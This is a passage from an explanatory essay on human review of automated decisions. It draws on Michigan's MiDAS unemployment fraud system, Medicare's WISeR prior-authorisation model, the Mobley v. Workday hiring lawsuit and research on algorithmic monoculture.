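| What a human must be able to do | Intervene and reconsider when the affected person asks | Understand, override and stop the system |
| Must a human approve each case first? | No, if an exception applies | No |

Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum share of errors that the human reviewer may miss. A lender could formally comply even if its reviewer misses nearly all of the model's errors.

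### Fraud findings without a human in Michigan

Michigan used this kind of gate for unemployment benefits from October 2013 to August 2015. Its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decided who qualified and who had committed fraud.

A fraud finding began with a flag, such as a mismatch between a claimant's records and an employer's. MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system found fraud, according to a federal appeals court's 2019 account of the allegations in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*. People could therefore be found to have committed fraud because they hadn't seen the questionnaire. Claimants who did hear from the agency could also struggle to reply. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports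 that the state's auditor general found the agency needed to explain its accusations better.

Michigan's penalty was four times the overpayment, the highest in the United States. Someone wrongly accused of taking $3,000 could owe $12,000 on top of the $3,000. The agency collected the money by garnishing wages and seizing income tax refunds, according to Government Technology.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state later re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%. The reviewed cases may have been more error-prone than the rest, but even if the other 31,206 findings were all correct, 39% of the total were wrong. In 5% of the reversals there had been no overpayment, according to Michigan Unemployment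 Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), so the system had accused people of fraudulently claiming money they were entitled to.

By May 2017 the agency had found that it owed refunds in 13% of the reversed cases and had paid out $722,093. That share understates the harm, because in many of the other cases the agency had not collected any of the penalty, but people had still lived with a fraud finding and a debt they might have had no hope of paying. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency later announced that the state was refunding more than $20.8 million.

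The money also came back too late to prevent much of the damage. A worker who lost part of each pay cheque in 2014 still had to pay rent each month, and a refund three years later doesn't reverse an eviction or the interest on a loan taken out to avoid one. A reversal didn't always end the dispute, either. Bridge Michigan quotes a claimant whom the state had cleared of fraud, and whose $614 tax refund it had intercepted, complaining that the state had no right to take anything.

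MiDAS would have done far less harm if a flag had only opened an investigation. The state can usually collect overpaid benefits a few months later, so it had little reason to take wages before a human had looked at the file. Michigan now requires staff to review every fraud accusation.

### Who can refuse care under WISeR

Medicare, the US health programme mainly for people over 65, is testing a gate that treats approvals and refusals differently. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Services Reduction (WISeR) model began on January 1, 2026, in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington, and runs until the end of 2031, according to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. CMS has hired companies that use AI to check requests for certain services, including knee arthroscopy and implanted nerve stimulators.

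The checks are a form of *prior authorisation*, in which a doctor or hospital asks whether Medicare will cover a service before providing it. The answer is either a provisional affirmation or a non-affirmation, according to the Federal Register's *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025). If the provider does not ask first, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

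According to CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*, a suitably licensed clinician has to review every non-affirmation, so software cannot issue one alone. Approvals have no matching rule, so the required review covers the cases where a mistake would deny a patient care. This makes sense if a wrong approval mainly wastes money, though an unnecessary operation can also hurt a patient.

How much the clinician protects patients depends on how often they disagree with the software and whether the company wants them to. CMS originally designed WISeR to pay companies a share of the spending they prevented, and it amended the payment method in December 2025. DLA Piper (2026) notes that Medicare auditors who earned contingency fees once issued so many denials that a large backlog of appeals built up. CMS has tried to offset the incentive to deny requests by auditing decisions and cutting payments for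 inaccurate ones, and it can expel a company that makes too many errors. According to a question-and-answer sheet published by Warren County, a provider can also resubmit a refused request any number of times at the company's expense, and the company is paid only once per patient.

Formal appeals are harder to reach. DLA Piper explains that a provider can appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim, or after a denial in pre-payment review. A hospital that goes ahead risks not being paid. If it doesn't go ahead, the patient goes untreated and there is no denied claim to appeal. The decision can then change only if the provider makes the effort to resubmit the request.

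The early data mostly concern delay. BHM Healthcare Solutions' *Early WISeR Model Data Shows Rising Delays in Medicare Prior Authorization* summarises an April 2026 report that hospitals had told Congress their Medicare patients were waiting longer for care. Hospitals have a financial interest in the outcome, but a new approval step would probably add some delay. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* analyses spending on the affected services from 2019 to 2025, which provides a baseline. Neither source measures how many refusals were wrong, and a fall in spending wouldn't reveal it, because wrong refusals also save money. CMS could estimate the number by having independent clinicians re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those never resubmitted.

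WISeR's legal basis is also in dispute. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the notice creating WISeR was a rule that CMS had to submit to Congress. A bill introduced in December 2025 would ban WISeR.

Outside WISeR, the requirements depend on the type of insurance. In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, federal regulations require a physician or other health professional with suitable expertise to review any denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it. A similar California law, in effect since January 2025, allows only licensed clinicians to make such denials for health insurers, whatever software the insurer uses. These rules specify who must make the refusal but, like the European ones, not how closely that person must examine the case.

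### Can a required reviewer make things worse?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that rules like these can do harm. Governments often accept an algorithm on the condition that a human oversees it. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight the rules expect, for the reasons found in experiments on automation bias. The rules then make a faulty system seem more legitimate than it is, because officials can answer any criticism by saying that a human makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on a caseworker instead of the officials who chose the system.

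Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm. An agency that could not show that its reviewers catch errors would not be allowed to count their review as a safeguard.

The usual reply is that human review fails when organisations do it badly, and that reviewers with enough authority, time and information can catch serious errors. MiDAS offers some support for this, since Michigan's staff reversed 93% of the 22,427 fraud findings they re-read. The files were no easier to judge than before, but the reviewers had a mandate to overturn findings and were looking at cases that everyone already suspected were wrong.

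That suspicion limits how far the example generalises. The re-examination followed a public scandal, and nobody expects a reviewer to read thousands of routine files as suspiciously. Errors were also extremely common, so the reviewers did not face the low-prevalence effect. The example shows that people can recognise this kind of error, which review depends on, but not that they would do so every day while working through a queue.

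Green and the reply agree more than they seem to, since both imply that an agency has to measure how well its reviewers work. Some failures would be clear from staffing alone. Suppose a company's software recommends 10,000 refusals a month. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes about 1,670 hours, the work of ten or eleven full-time clinicians. If the company employs one clinician who works half-time on these reviews, each file gets about 30 seconds. A regulator could rule out serious review there without opening a file. Adequate staffing would not prove that reviews are serious, so the agency would also need to plant known mistakes in the queue.

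Authority is harder to measure. A clinician who may overturn the software but has to justify each reversal to a manager has less authority than the job description suggests. Information matters most when the affected person has the missing fact. A reviewer at Michigan's agency who saw only the mismatch and an unanswered questionnaire would probably have confirmed the fraud finding, whereas a phone call to the claimant might have settled the matter. If an agency can't provide these conditions, Green's conclusion holds, and the agency should not use the reviewer's presence to justify the system.

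### Job applicants and Mobley v. Workday

The question of responsibility also arises in hiring, because many employers buy their screening software from the same few companies. In February 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man in his 40s, sued Workday, whose software employers use to screen applicants. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability.

Workday could argue, as SCHUFA did, that its customers make the decisions. The court rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be the employers' "agent", according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). The court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. The American and European courts applied different laws, but both considered how customers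 use the output, not only who formally decides.

In May 2025 the court let applicants aged 40 and over pursue the age claim together. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that Mobley had met a low standard by alleging a "unified policy" of using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from *disparate impact*, in which a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others. According to HR Dive, two federal appeals courts agree with Workday, but the California district court hearing the case took the opposite view in 2017.

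Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, concluded that an order of March 6, 2026, on parts of the complaint changed little, though some commentators read a great deal into it. In a June ruling that went further, Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California's anti-discrimination law to proceed and rejected Workday's argument that the law did not cover applicants outside California who were seeking jobs elsewhere, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026). A disability claim concerning indirect signs of disability, such as gaps in employment, also survived, according to ASE, which adds that an appeals court could overturn the ruling on out-of-state applicants.

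None of these rulings decides whether Workday's software discriminated. At this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law. Duane Morris lawyers stress this about the June decision. But if the claim about out-of-state applicants stands, a software company based in California could be liable there for rejections across the country.

### The same rejection everywhere

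If every employer uses the same model, an applicant it wrongly rejects can be shut out of every job instead of just one. Researchers call this shared reliance on one model *algorithmic monoculture*. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls the result *outcome homogenization*. In the most extreme case, every company interviews the same candidates and none interviews the rest.

Suppose each employer's screening wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants, and 10,000 qualified people apply to all of them:

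| Number of employers | Rejected by all, if errors are independent | Rejected by all, if employers share one model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 80 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 3 | 2,000 |

Every employer has the same error rate in both columns, so an audit of any one employer would find no difference between them. Results for different models with correlated errors would fall between the two columns. For example, two employers whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 would both reject the same 1,200 people.

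Employers can lose as well. Kleinberg and Raghavan, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), analysed two firms that each choose between their own ranking of candidates and a shared algorithm's. In one of their examples, the firms hire candidates A and B if only one of them uses the algorithm. If both use it, whichever hires first takes A and the other takes C, the algorithm's next choice. If B is better than C, the second firm would have hired better with its own ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that each firm can have good reason to adopt the algorithm even though they make worse hires on average when both use it.

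*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) cites a finding that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same résumé-screening service. They may not all use the same model, because a service can build a separate one for each job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) checked for shared models in data from pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through computer games. It found 42 models that different employers shared, but very few people had applied to two employers using the same one.

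The decisions weren't independent, though, even with separate models. Applicants could take the pymetrics games only once every 330 days, so the results of one bad session were used for every employer they applied to in that time. Of the applicants with four applications, 10% weren't recommended for any of the jobs. That figure alone doesn't show the effect of sharing results, since four independent models that each rejected 56% of applicants would also reject about 10% of people all four times. But the pymetrics case does show that employers can share an applicant's data without sharing a model, as lenders do when they all consult one credit bureau.

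Employers that switch to general language models may still have this problem even if they choose different suppliers, because such models often make the same mistakes. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites earlier work in which several language models all rejected some of the same candidates. Its own analysis finds that the models' biases are also correlated, so candidates from some groups are more likely than others to be rejected by every model.

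*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions how much of this is a harm. The philosopher Kathleen Creel counts people as having had a chance at a job only if a human considered their application, and on that view a shared screening model denies some people any chance. The paper looks instead at who ends up with a job. The difference matters because the number of vacancies may be fixed. If five employers have one vacancy each and ten qualified people apply, five of them will not get a job, whichever software the employers use.

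This is a good answer for a single round of hiring, but people apply for jobs over many years. If employers share a stable model, the same five people can lose every time for a reason unrelated to how well they would do the work, whereas independent errors would give them a fresh chance each year. The answer is also much weaker for credit and medical care. A lender that wrongly refuses one borrower doesn't have to lend to another, and when Medicare wrongly refuses a patient's operation, the place doesn't go to someone who needed it more.

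Mistakes are also harder to discover when employers share a model. If employers judge separately, one may hire a person whom another rejected, and that person's good work shows that the rejection was wrong. When they all reject the same people, no employer ever sees that evidence. An applicant who wins an appeal to one employer still has the same score when applying to the next, so applicants need a way to challenge the score with the company that produced it, which can correct it for every employer.
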